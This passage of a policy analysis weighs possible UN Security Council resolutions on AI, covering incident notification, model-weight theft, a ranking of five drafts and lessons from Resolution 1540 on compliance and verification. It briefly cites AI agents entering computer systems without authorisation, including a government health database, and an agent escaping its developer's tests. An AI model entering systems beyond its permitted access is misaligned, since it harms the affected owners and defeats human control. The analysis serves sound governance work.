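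Neither government published much more. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement was one page long, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described it as light on details. Bessent said on November 10 that each side would alert the other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the purpose was to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

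The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition. The United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China just before the meeting, but the talks went ahead anyway, which is a good sign for a narrow agreement. Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails in September, so his view had shifted within two months.

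The Council has turned a deal between two powers into law for others before. On September 14, 2013, the United States and Russia agreed in Geneva on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons. Thirteen days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which endorsed the plan and made it binding. But that deal had precise dates and quantities, and it put the burden on Syria. The AI channel has no published terms to endorse, and the burden of any deal would fall on the two countries that negotiated it.

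A closer match in substance is the agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971 to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of one of its nuclear weapons. They kept the agreement bilateral and did not ask the Council to extend it to other states. The United States, which opposes global governance of AI, may well prefer a bilateral agreement now too.

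A text that avoids new institutions would have the best chance. It could require states to warn each other directly:

> *Decides* that, if an AI system operated from a State's territory enters another State's computer systems without authorisation, the first State shall promptly notify the other, and that each State shall name a contact point to send and receive such notices.

This clause would have required the United States to tell Australia about the OpenAI agent in its health statistics database. It would not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, because both companies are American. The clause sets no compute threshold and needs no definition of frontier AI. No committee would collect the reports, so other countries would learn nothing from an incident unless the two governments chose to tell them.

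Russia would object that computer intrusions belong in the UN's Global Mechanism on information security. The sponsors could reasonably respond by having the clause tell states to use the UN directory of contact points for cyber incidents, which states have run since 2024 and which more than a hundred joined in its first months. Russia could then claim that the Council was supporting a process that Moscow helped to create.

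All the major powers would also worry, less publicly, that reporting accidents faithfully would invite questions about each intrusion they didn't report, because their intelligence services break into foreign computers on purpose. The clause would therefore need an exception for authorised operations, or an understanding that states weren't expected to report them. Under either, a state could pass off an attack as an accident or keep quiet about an embarrassing accident.

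Notification cannot prevent a loss of control because it comes after the event, but it can shorten one if the state whose systems an agent has entered quickly learns what it is dealing with. It can also stop that state from mistaking the intrusion for a foreign attack.

### Theft of model weights

A draft on weights would adapt the rules on securing materials in paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540:

> *Decides* that all States shall require anyone who holds the unpublished weights of a covered model to protect them against theft by non-State actors, and to inform the national authority promptly of any theft.

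In principle every government gains, since none wants a criminal gang to have its best model. Resolution 1540 and the treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material, which states adopted in 1979 and strengthened in 2005, are close precedents.

The words "by non-State actors" make the draft easier to accept but also much weaker. In 2024 the American research institute RAND described five levels of security for model weights, each sufficient against stronger attackers than the last. Protection against organised criminals and dishonest employees is only the third level. The top two are for attacks by states, which are the more serious threat to a frontier model. A duty limited to theft by non-State actors would require the leading companies to do roughly what a sensible company would already want to do. It would help most with smaller developers whose models are still dangerous and whose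 security is poor.

If a sponsor dropped those words, the draft would cover espionage between the permanent members, and at least one of them would refuse to discuss it. Keeping the words would not remove the problem entirely, because governments use hired hackers and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a hacker is acting under a state's authority.

China would scrutinize the definition of theft. American companies have accused Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation, which requires access only to a model's answers, not its weights. If the United States tried to count that as theft, China would almost certainly block the text. China would also want the text to make clear that the duty doesn't discourage developers from publishing weights, and the word "unpublished" does that.

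The American objection is simpler. Most of the companies that would have to comply are American, and the administration prefers to rely on their promises. The draft also needs a definition of a covered model, so the sponsors would have to reopen the argument about compute thresholds. It wouldn't cover published models, misuse by paying customers, or an agent that escapes from its developer's tests.

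### Ranking the five drafts

The ranks below are judgments based on the evidence in late 2026. The first column of ranks shows how likely the Council is to adopt each draft in some binding or formal form, and the second shows how much danger the draft would remove if states obeyed it. The ranks for the weapons draft assume that it bans use and omits the clause on safeguards.

| Draft | Chance of adoption | Risk reduced | Most likely objection |
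|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist use of AI | 1 | 5 | Disputes over who is a terrorist |
| AI and weapons of mass destruction | 2 | 4 | Russia: existing duties are enough, or must cover its accusations |
| Human control of nuclear launches | 3 | 3 | Russia and the United States: no outside scrutiny of their forces |
| Notification of incidents | 4 | 1 | United States: a bilateral channel is enough |
| Theft of weights | 5 | 2 | United States and China: burden on companies, meaning of theft |

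In nine of the ten possible pairs among the five drafts, the draft more likely to avoid a veto would reduce less risk. The exception is the pair of drafts on notification and weights, where the notification draft is better on both counts. A sponsor with time for only one text about the companies should choose notification.

The nuclear draft is the hardest to rank. A nuclear war would be worse than anything else in the table, but no government says it wants to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and the promise is weakest on the systems that inform the decision. Someone who thinks competition will push governments towards automatic launch could reasonably rank the draft first for risk reduced. The two rankings would then still disagree on seven out of ten pairs.

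The clash would probably remain even if the ranks changed in other ways, because permanent members object most to duties that change what their own companies and agencies do, and those are the duties that deal with frontier AI. For example, if the weapons draft included the clause on safeguards, it would move up the list of risks reduced, perhaps to the top, but it would lose much of its lead in votes.

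Narrowing a draft doesn't deal with every objection either. The Trump administration might oppose any resolution with AI in its title, however modest. Sponsors of the terrorism and weapons drafts can avoid this by putting a paragraph on AI into a resolution that the Council needs anyway, as members did with the protection of medical care in war. They can't do the same with the notification draft.

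Sponsors would also need nine votes. The elected members from developing countries have asked for computing power and training, and none of the five drafts offers them any. A paragraph modelled on Resolution 1540, inviting capable states to assist those that lack experts, would commit the permanent members to little and might win the votes of two or three members.

### A first step or the only step

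Supporters of a narrow text usually argue that it could lead to a broader one. The Council would have agreed that a particular use of AI can threaten the peace, governments would have named officials to deal with it, and later sponsors could reuse the wording. The Center on International Cooperation sees AI governance moving at three scales: coalitions of like-minded states, the US–China deal on incidents, and the UN's universal processes. It thinks the three might eventually converge in the UN processes. A narrow resolution could bring them together sooner.

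Counter-terrorism supports this view, because the Council kept adding duties after Resolution 1373, including a 2014 ban on travelling abroad to join terrorist groups and a 2017 requirement for passenger data systems. Resolution 1540 supports it much less. In it the Council promised "further decisions" if necessary, but in the twenty-two years since, it has extended the Committee and asked states to try harder without adding any major duty. One likely reason for the difference is that terrorists kept attacking, while no group has used a nuclear weapon or caused mass deaths with a biological one. On that evidence, the Council would probably expand a narrow AI resolution only if incidents continued.

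Critics reply that governments have limited attention and would use it on a text that does not constrain frontier developers. Their best historical example is the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the parties could not agree on inspections. Radioactive fallout, the part of testing that had most alarmed the public, largely went away, and so did much of the public pressure for a complete ban. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. States did not adopt a complete ban until 1996, and it is still not in force.

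That case is strong but not decisive. The 1963 treaty removed most of the fallout from nuclear tests, and five years later the same three governments opened the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. Nobody can show that they would have agreed to a complete ban if they had refused the partial one. The argument is weaker for AI in one respect, because on current evidence a broad resolution would be vetoed, so a narrow one doesn't displace anything that could pass now. It is stronger in another, because a terrorism text would remove very little of the danger from frontier AI and would still let ministers say that the Council had acted.

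Suppose the notification draft would reduce risk ten times as much as the terrorism draft but were one-twentieth as likely to pass. The terrorism draft would then do twice as much good on average. An accident that more than doubled the notification draft's chance of passing would reverse the comparison, and adopting the terrorism draft first would then be a mistake if it used up the interest the accident had created. These figures are guesses, but they show that the order in which sponsors bring the drafts matters as much as the drafts themselves.

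Careful drafting could avoid some of the damage. In exchange for its vote, the United States might ask for a sentence stating that nothing in the resolution affects the development of AI by private companies. Opponents would quote that sentence against every later text, so the sponsors should limit it to "this resolution" or refuse it. They should also ask for a review that has a fixed date and must cover incidents. If another AI agent gets into a government's systems before that date, the Council would already have a meeting scheduled and a text open for changes.

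## Getting states to comply after adoption

After adopting a resolution, the Council depends on 193 governments to pass laws, hire inspectors and prosecute violators, and it can do very little about a government that doesn't. Resolution 1540 has been in force for twenty-two years, so it is the best evidence of what a binding resolution on AI could achieve.

### How the 1540 Committee keeps track

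A state first sends the Committee a national report on the steps it has taken or plans to take. The Committee's experts copy the information into a matrix, a standard table with a field for each element of the resolution, such as a law against private chemical weapons or a system for licensing exports. They add information from other official sources, including what the government has told other international organisations. The state can comment on the draft, and the Committee publishes the finished matrix only if the state agrees.

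Many of the fields take one of four entries:

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | The Committee found evidence that the state has taken a relevant step |
| ? | The law or measure cited may be incomplete or beside the point |
| NA | The state has declared in a binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities |
| Blank | There is too little information to enter anything |

In *1540 Matrices*, a guide on its website, the 1540 Committee explains that the matrices are "not a tool for measuring compliance" and that an X doesn't show that a state has fully met its duty. The Committee can base an X on a law or simply on "executive behaviour". Under the same rules, an AI committee might give the United States an X for testing based on the June 2026 executive order, even though companies can choose whether to participate.

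A Group of Experts with nine posts does most of this work. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), three of the posts were vacant in March 2026, leaving six experts for 193 states, or about one for every 32. The Committee also had no chair because Council members were still arguing over who would run which committee, so the United States, as that month's Council president, was due to present the Committee's work.

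The 1540 Committee's experts can't act on their own initiative. Each of their proposals goes through a no-objection procedure, so any of the fifteen members can block it. Britain complained to the Council in March that "unwarranted objections" were still keeping the experts away from outreach events (UK government, *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*). The United States has made the same complaint and wants the experts to have more freedom, while Russia wants them under the Committee's strict direction. On AI the two countries might well swap positions, since American companies would be the main subject of the experts' work.

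### What happens to a state that does nothing

When a state does not report on how it is implementing Resolution 1540, the 1540 Committee writes to it. By October 2025, 185 states had sent at least one report and eight had not. The Committee had written to those eight in September to remind them and offer help (1540 Committee, 2025).

The Council has never punished a state for ignoring Resolution 1540, though it has imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran under separate resolutions over their weapons programmes. The 1540 Committee's experts visit a country only at its invitation, and made four visits in the year to October 2025. When the Committee reviewed the resolution in 2016, some members resisted anything that looked like "naming and shaming" or that burdened small countries with no weapons-related materials to steal, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540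 Committee)* (2016).

The 1540 Committee's gentle approach has probably helped participation. More than 97 per cent of states attended at least one event on the resolution between 2011 and 2016, and 157 have named an official as their point of contact. Pakistan, which ruled out inspections when it voted for the resolution in 2004, might not have accepted a stricter system. But the Committee gets most of its information from what governments choose to tell it.

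### Offers of help that rarely become help

Many governments fail to comply because they lack experts, money or legislative time. Resolution 1540 therefore invites richer states to assist, and its Committee matches requests for help with offers. Developing countries would want an AI resolution to copy this assistance system more than any other part.

The 1540 Committee's system for handling states' requests for assistance has worked badly. Between 2011 and 2016 the Committee received 14 requests, which drew 45 responses. Security Council Report found very few cases in which a response addressed the request and led to assistance. The 1540 Committee (2016) admitted that the system needed "substantial improvement". The UN trust fund behind it could pay for visits and workshops but not for projects that needed equipment and training.

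A conference in Addis Ababa in April 2016 went better. The African Union brought 12 of the 16 African states that had asked for help together with potential donors, and each state could meet the donors privately. In November 2024 the Committee revised its procedures to pass requests on faster. The chair told the Council in August 2025 of 33 requests from 24 states, according to the UN's account of the meeting. But only five new requests arrived in the year to October, when 46 states and 20 organisations were listed as offering help.

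An AI resolution that offered computing power through 1540's system of voluntary assistance would probably disappoint the governments that voted for it, because a cluster of a thousand H100s costs a donor tens of millions of dollars, far more than a workshop. Sponsors who need those votes should secure pledges of money or chips before the vote instead of relying on a paragraph in the resolution that invites them.

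### Renewals from 2006 to 2022

The Council first gave the Committee a two-year mandate and has renewed it six times since. The preamble of *Resolution 2663 (2022)* lists the main steps.

| Resolution | Date | Effect on the Committee |
|---|---|---|
| 1673 | April 27, 2006 | Two more years |
| 1810 | April 25, 2008 | Three more years |
| 1977 | April 20, 2011 | Ten years, with two full reviews |
| 2325 | December 15, 2016 | No change of term; endorsed the 2016 review |
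| 2572 | April 22, 2021 | Ten months |
| 2622 | February 25, 2022 | Nine months |
| 2663 | November 30, 2022 | Ten years, to November 30, 2032 |

These votes were easier than the talks that preceded them. In 2022 Mexico chaired the Committee and drafted the resolution renewing its mandate. Russia blocked an annex that set out what the Committee's experts could do, then circulated a rival draft that only extended the mandate. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022), Mexico dropped the annex, the members left the experts' role for the Committee to settle, and the Council voted unanimously. Russia had warned that year against turning the Committee into "an invigilator, controller or judge".

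The members took more than two months to negotiate the accompanying review, arguing over how to refer to new and emerging technologies, among other things, and ended with fairly general recommendations. Any attempt to bring AI into Resolution 1540 through the 2027 review is likely to meet the same argument, with more at stake.

### Paper laws and working controls

The 2016 review gives the clearest figures on what states had done. By then 91 per cent had reported, which left seventeen that had not, most of them in Africa. The number of measures recorded in the matrices had risen by 7 per cent on average since 2011, and by nearly 12 per cent among the states that had started furthest behind. Laws that prohibit private groups from having the weapons had grown faster:

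- nuclear weapons, up 17 per cent;
- chemical weapons, up 15 per cent;
- biological weapons, up 13 per cent.

Enforcement had improved more slowly, and the Committee saw the most room for improvement in the controls on materials that paragraph 3 requires. These percentages track growth in recorded measures, so they don't show what share of its duties any state had met. They do show that governments found it easier to pass prohibitions than to secure materials.

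That kind of accounting works especially poorly for biological materials. A thief can grow a new stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, so a laboratory may find nothing missing after a theft. Copying model weights leaves just as little trace, so a duty to protect them would resemble the part of Resolution 1540 that is hardest to check.

Critics conclude that compliance with Resolution 1540 has mostly been on paper. *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)*, a commentary from APLN, an Asia-Pacific network on nuclear policy, argues that phrases such as "appropriate effective" controls are too vague to work in practice. Controls also fail where no government can enforce them, as in the parts of Syria and Iraq where Islamic State made and used mustard gas in 2015 and 2016.

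Malaysia's experience is the best answer to the critics. The centrifuge parts that inspectors found on the ship *BBC China* in 2003 came from a Malaysian factory, and Malaysia had no general law on exporting such goods. It passed the Strategic Trade Act in 2010. On July 14, 2025, its trade ministry used the Act to control the export, transit and trans-shipment (moving goods through a country on their way to another) of high-performance AI chips, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), a bulletin on trade controls. The ministry needed only a directive because the permits, officials and penalties were already in place.

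Washington had pressed Malaysia to act in both 2010 and 2025, so the resolution was not the only cause. It gave Malaysia an international duty to cite, while American pressure supplied much of the motive. This fits the two explanations of compliance that *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?*, a doctoral dissertation, takes from earlier research. On the managerial view, states fall short because rules are unclear, they have too few officials and laws take time to pass. On the enforcement view, governments weigh the advantages and disadvantages of complying, including outside pressure. Training and legal advice help with managerial problems but do almost nothing to change how governments weigh compliance.

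Research on export controls supports assessing states' laws and their enforcement separately. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) ranks 200 countries' controls on sensitive trade using 104 indicators. It scores legislation separately from the adequacy of enforcement, as Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso explain in a summary. A report on chip controls among American allies, carried by the Republic of Agora (2025), similarly concludes that missing legal powers don't fully explain why allies fail to match US controls, and that their capacity and willingness to enforce also matter.

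The record therefore supports the critics on enforcement and the defenders on legislation. Criminal laws on biological weapons have clearly become more common since 2004, many states have officials who work on the subject, and 39 have written voluntary action plans. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* examines this coordination and training for lessons on making rules work in cyberspace. Nobody can show how many thefts or sales the laws prevented. The Malaysian case is still encouraging for a drafter, because the law proved useful fifteen years later against a product that hardly existed when parliament passed it.

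### Which states an AI duty would depend on

Resolution 1540 needed every state because a smuggler could use any port. Frontier AI development is concentrated in far fewer states. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. If the other 191 of the UN's 193 members obeyed a duty to register and test models but those two did not, 99 per cent of members would comply and most frontier training would remain outside the rules.

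The list of states that matter changes with the duty:

| Duty | States that would have to act first | Use of reports from everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Register training runs, test models, protect weights | United States and China, then a few with smaller developers, such as Britain, France, Canada and South Korea | Very little for now |
| Control exports of chips and the machines that make them | United States, China, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea | Little |
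| Stop illegal trans-shipment of chips | Trading hubs such as Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | High, since traders can change route |
| Identify large cloud customers | Every host of large data centres, including the Gulf states, India, Ireland and Malaysia | Moderate, and rising as hosts spread |

That comes to perhaps twenty states. Taiwan is missing from the table, although its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. It isn't a UN member, so it has no vote and no matrix in the 1540 system, and China would block any text that treated it as a state. The Council would have to rely on Taiwan's own export laws and its wish to stay on good terms with Washington.

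Universal reporting could take little effort for the other 170 or so governments. A state with nothing to regulate would file its one-page declaration each year, and the committee would enter NA in most fields. But collecting reports from 185 states under Resolution 1540 took twenty-one years, so an AI committee could spend much of its time requesting overdue declarations from countries that have nothing to report.

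The reports are more useful on chips. If nineteen trading hubs check their shipments and the twentieth does not, smugglers will use the twentieth. New hubs can also appear quickly. Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, had very few data centres in 2020 but within five years was one of Asia's busiest sites for new ones. Renewing the declarations every year would catch such changes.

Hubs also have a reason to comply without any incentive from the committee, because they need imported chips. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets rules against money laundering, has no power to punish anyone, but it publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere treat those countries with more suspicion. An AI committee that published a list of gaps could have the same effect if chip makers' governments considered the list when granting export licences.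 Developing countries would see this as proof that the resolution protected the leaders' advantage, unless a clean record also made chips easier to buy.

### What an AI committee could check

A committee that copied the 1540 system could check whether a state has the required law. Checking compliance beyond that would be easiest with chips, because two governments usually hold a record of the same shipment. Suppose the exporting country reports 8,000 H100s sold to a buyer in another state, and that state's register shows only 5,000. The committee could find the gap by comparing the records, without an inspection. It would have reason to ask about the missing 3,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about a hundred days. The method fails if neither government reports the shipment, or if a smuggler never declares the goods.

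Training runs are harder to check. The committee could compare the computation a developer declares with the amount its chips could have performed. A site with 29,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁶ useful operations in a hundred days. If its operator registers a run of 5 × 10²⁵ over that period, half the capacity is unexplained. The chips might have sat idle, served customers or trained a second, unregistered model. Electricity use wouldn't settle the question, because such a site draws roughly 40 megawatts whether it is training a model or running one. Only the operator's logs could distinguish these cases. The committee would need a right to see them, and Resolution 1540 gives nobody such a right.

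The results of model tests are the hardest to check from outside. A committee could confirm that a test took place, that the evaluator had no financial tie to the developer and that the test covered the required dangers. To confirm the result, someone would have to repeat the test with access to the model. Sharing the findings is also dangerous, because a full account of how a model helped a tester with a pathogen would help the people the resolution is meant to stop, and it could leak from a committee of fifteen governments.

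Two national institutes could instead test each other's models and tell the committee only whether their results agreed. The United States and China have discussed exchanging methods for testing advanced models, but handing over the models themselves would go much further.

### Who would do the checking

The New York University paper on AI and the Council lists a lack of structured access to technical expertise first among the Council's practical gaps. On September 2, 2026, the Council held an informal dialogue on using AI to prevent conflict, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, but it has no regular way to consult the experts the rest of the UN has gathered.

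A group modelled on the 1540 experts would have nine posts, some of them empty, while the EU's evaluation unit has 36. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs a few hundred inspectors for nuclear material, which is easier to measure than a model's abilities. The UN would also be competing for staff with AI companies that pay far more, and many of the best candidates would have worked for a company under review.

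*Enhancing Implementation of U.N. Security Council Resolution 1540* (2007), from Stanford's CISAC, recommended a longer or indefinite mandate, more money, a lasting staff of independent professionals, freedom to request information from particular states, and a voluntary fund to pay for compliance. The Council granted the longer mandate in 2011, but the experts still need the members' consent for each proposal, which leaves them far less independent than CISAC recommended.

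An AI committee could make better use of nine posts by giving most of them to specialists in customs, trade data and incident investigation, who could compare chip records and collect incident reports without access to a frontier model. For questions about models, the committee could consult the General Assembly's scientific panel on general risks and national testing institutes on particular systems. But the institutes would be judging their own countries' companies, so relying on them would do little to build trust between the United States and China.

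### When a permanent member breaks the rules

The committee would have almost no power over the states that matter most. Because it would work by consensus, any permanent member could block a critical report. A permanent member could also refuse to let its matrix be published, or veto sanctions against itself. Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions about peaceful settlement, under Chapter VI or through regional bodies, and not on enforcement under Chapter VII.

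The Council could not establish the facts for itself in two disputes over banned weapons. After a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, Britain accused Russia and took the matter to the Council, which met but took no action. More than twenty governments expelled Russian diplomats instead. Russia's 2022 accusation about American biological work in Ukraine was far weaker than Britain's. The Council took no action on it either, although Russia made it under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, which allows a complaint to the Council. Russia had not used the article before, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

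A permanent member can also end monitoring by vetoing its renewal. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, after the panel had reported on suspected North Korean arms supplies to Russia. The panel closed at the end of April. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team outside the UN. According to Security Council Report, in March 2026 Russia disputed that the agenda item for a briefing on the Iran sanctions committee still existed.

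These cases complicate putting a time limit on an AI resolution, because one permanent member could then end the duties by vetoing their renewal. The sanctions on North Korea stayed in force after their monitors' mandate ended because the sanctions had no end date. Sponsors could give the duties a long term, perhaps ten years, and the committee a shorter one, so that a dispute over the experts wouldn't end the duties. That would partly answer the complaint about permanent legislation without giving states an early way out.

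Even a willing American president would probably need Congress to pass a law covering purely domestic AI training, and the Council can't make it do so. The United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the president carry out Council decisions under Article 41 by restricting economic relations and communications with foreign countries. That could support controls on chip exports or foreign cloud customers, but it doesn't clearly cover an American company training a model in Texas for American users.

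Pressure on the United States would therefore have to come from elsewhere. The European Union can already fine American developers and restrict their models in its market, and other governments could make compliance with the resolution a condition of public contracts. Both measures work better against companies that sell abroad than against military laboratories or developers that keep their best models for internal use.

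A duty to notify the affected state directly would work better than a duty to report to a committee. If an American AI agent entered a government's health database, that government would have its own logs and a reason to complain. It could publish the evidence, summon the American ambassador or ask for a debate in the General Assembly, and a Security Council veto could not block any of these steps.
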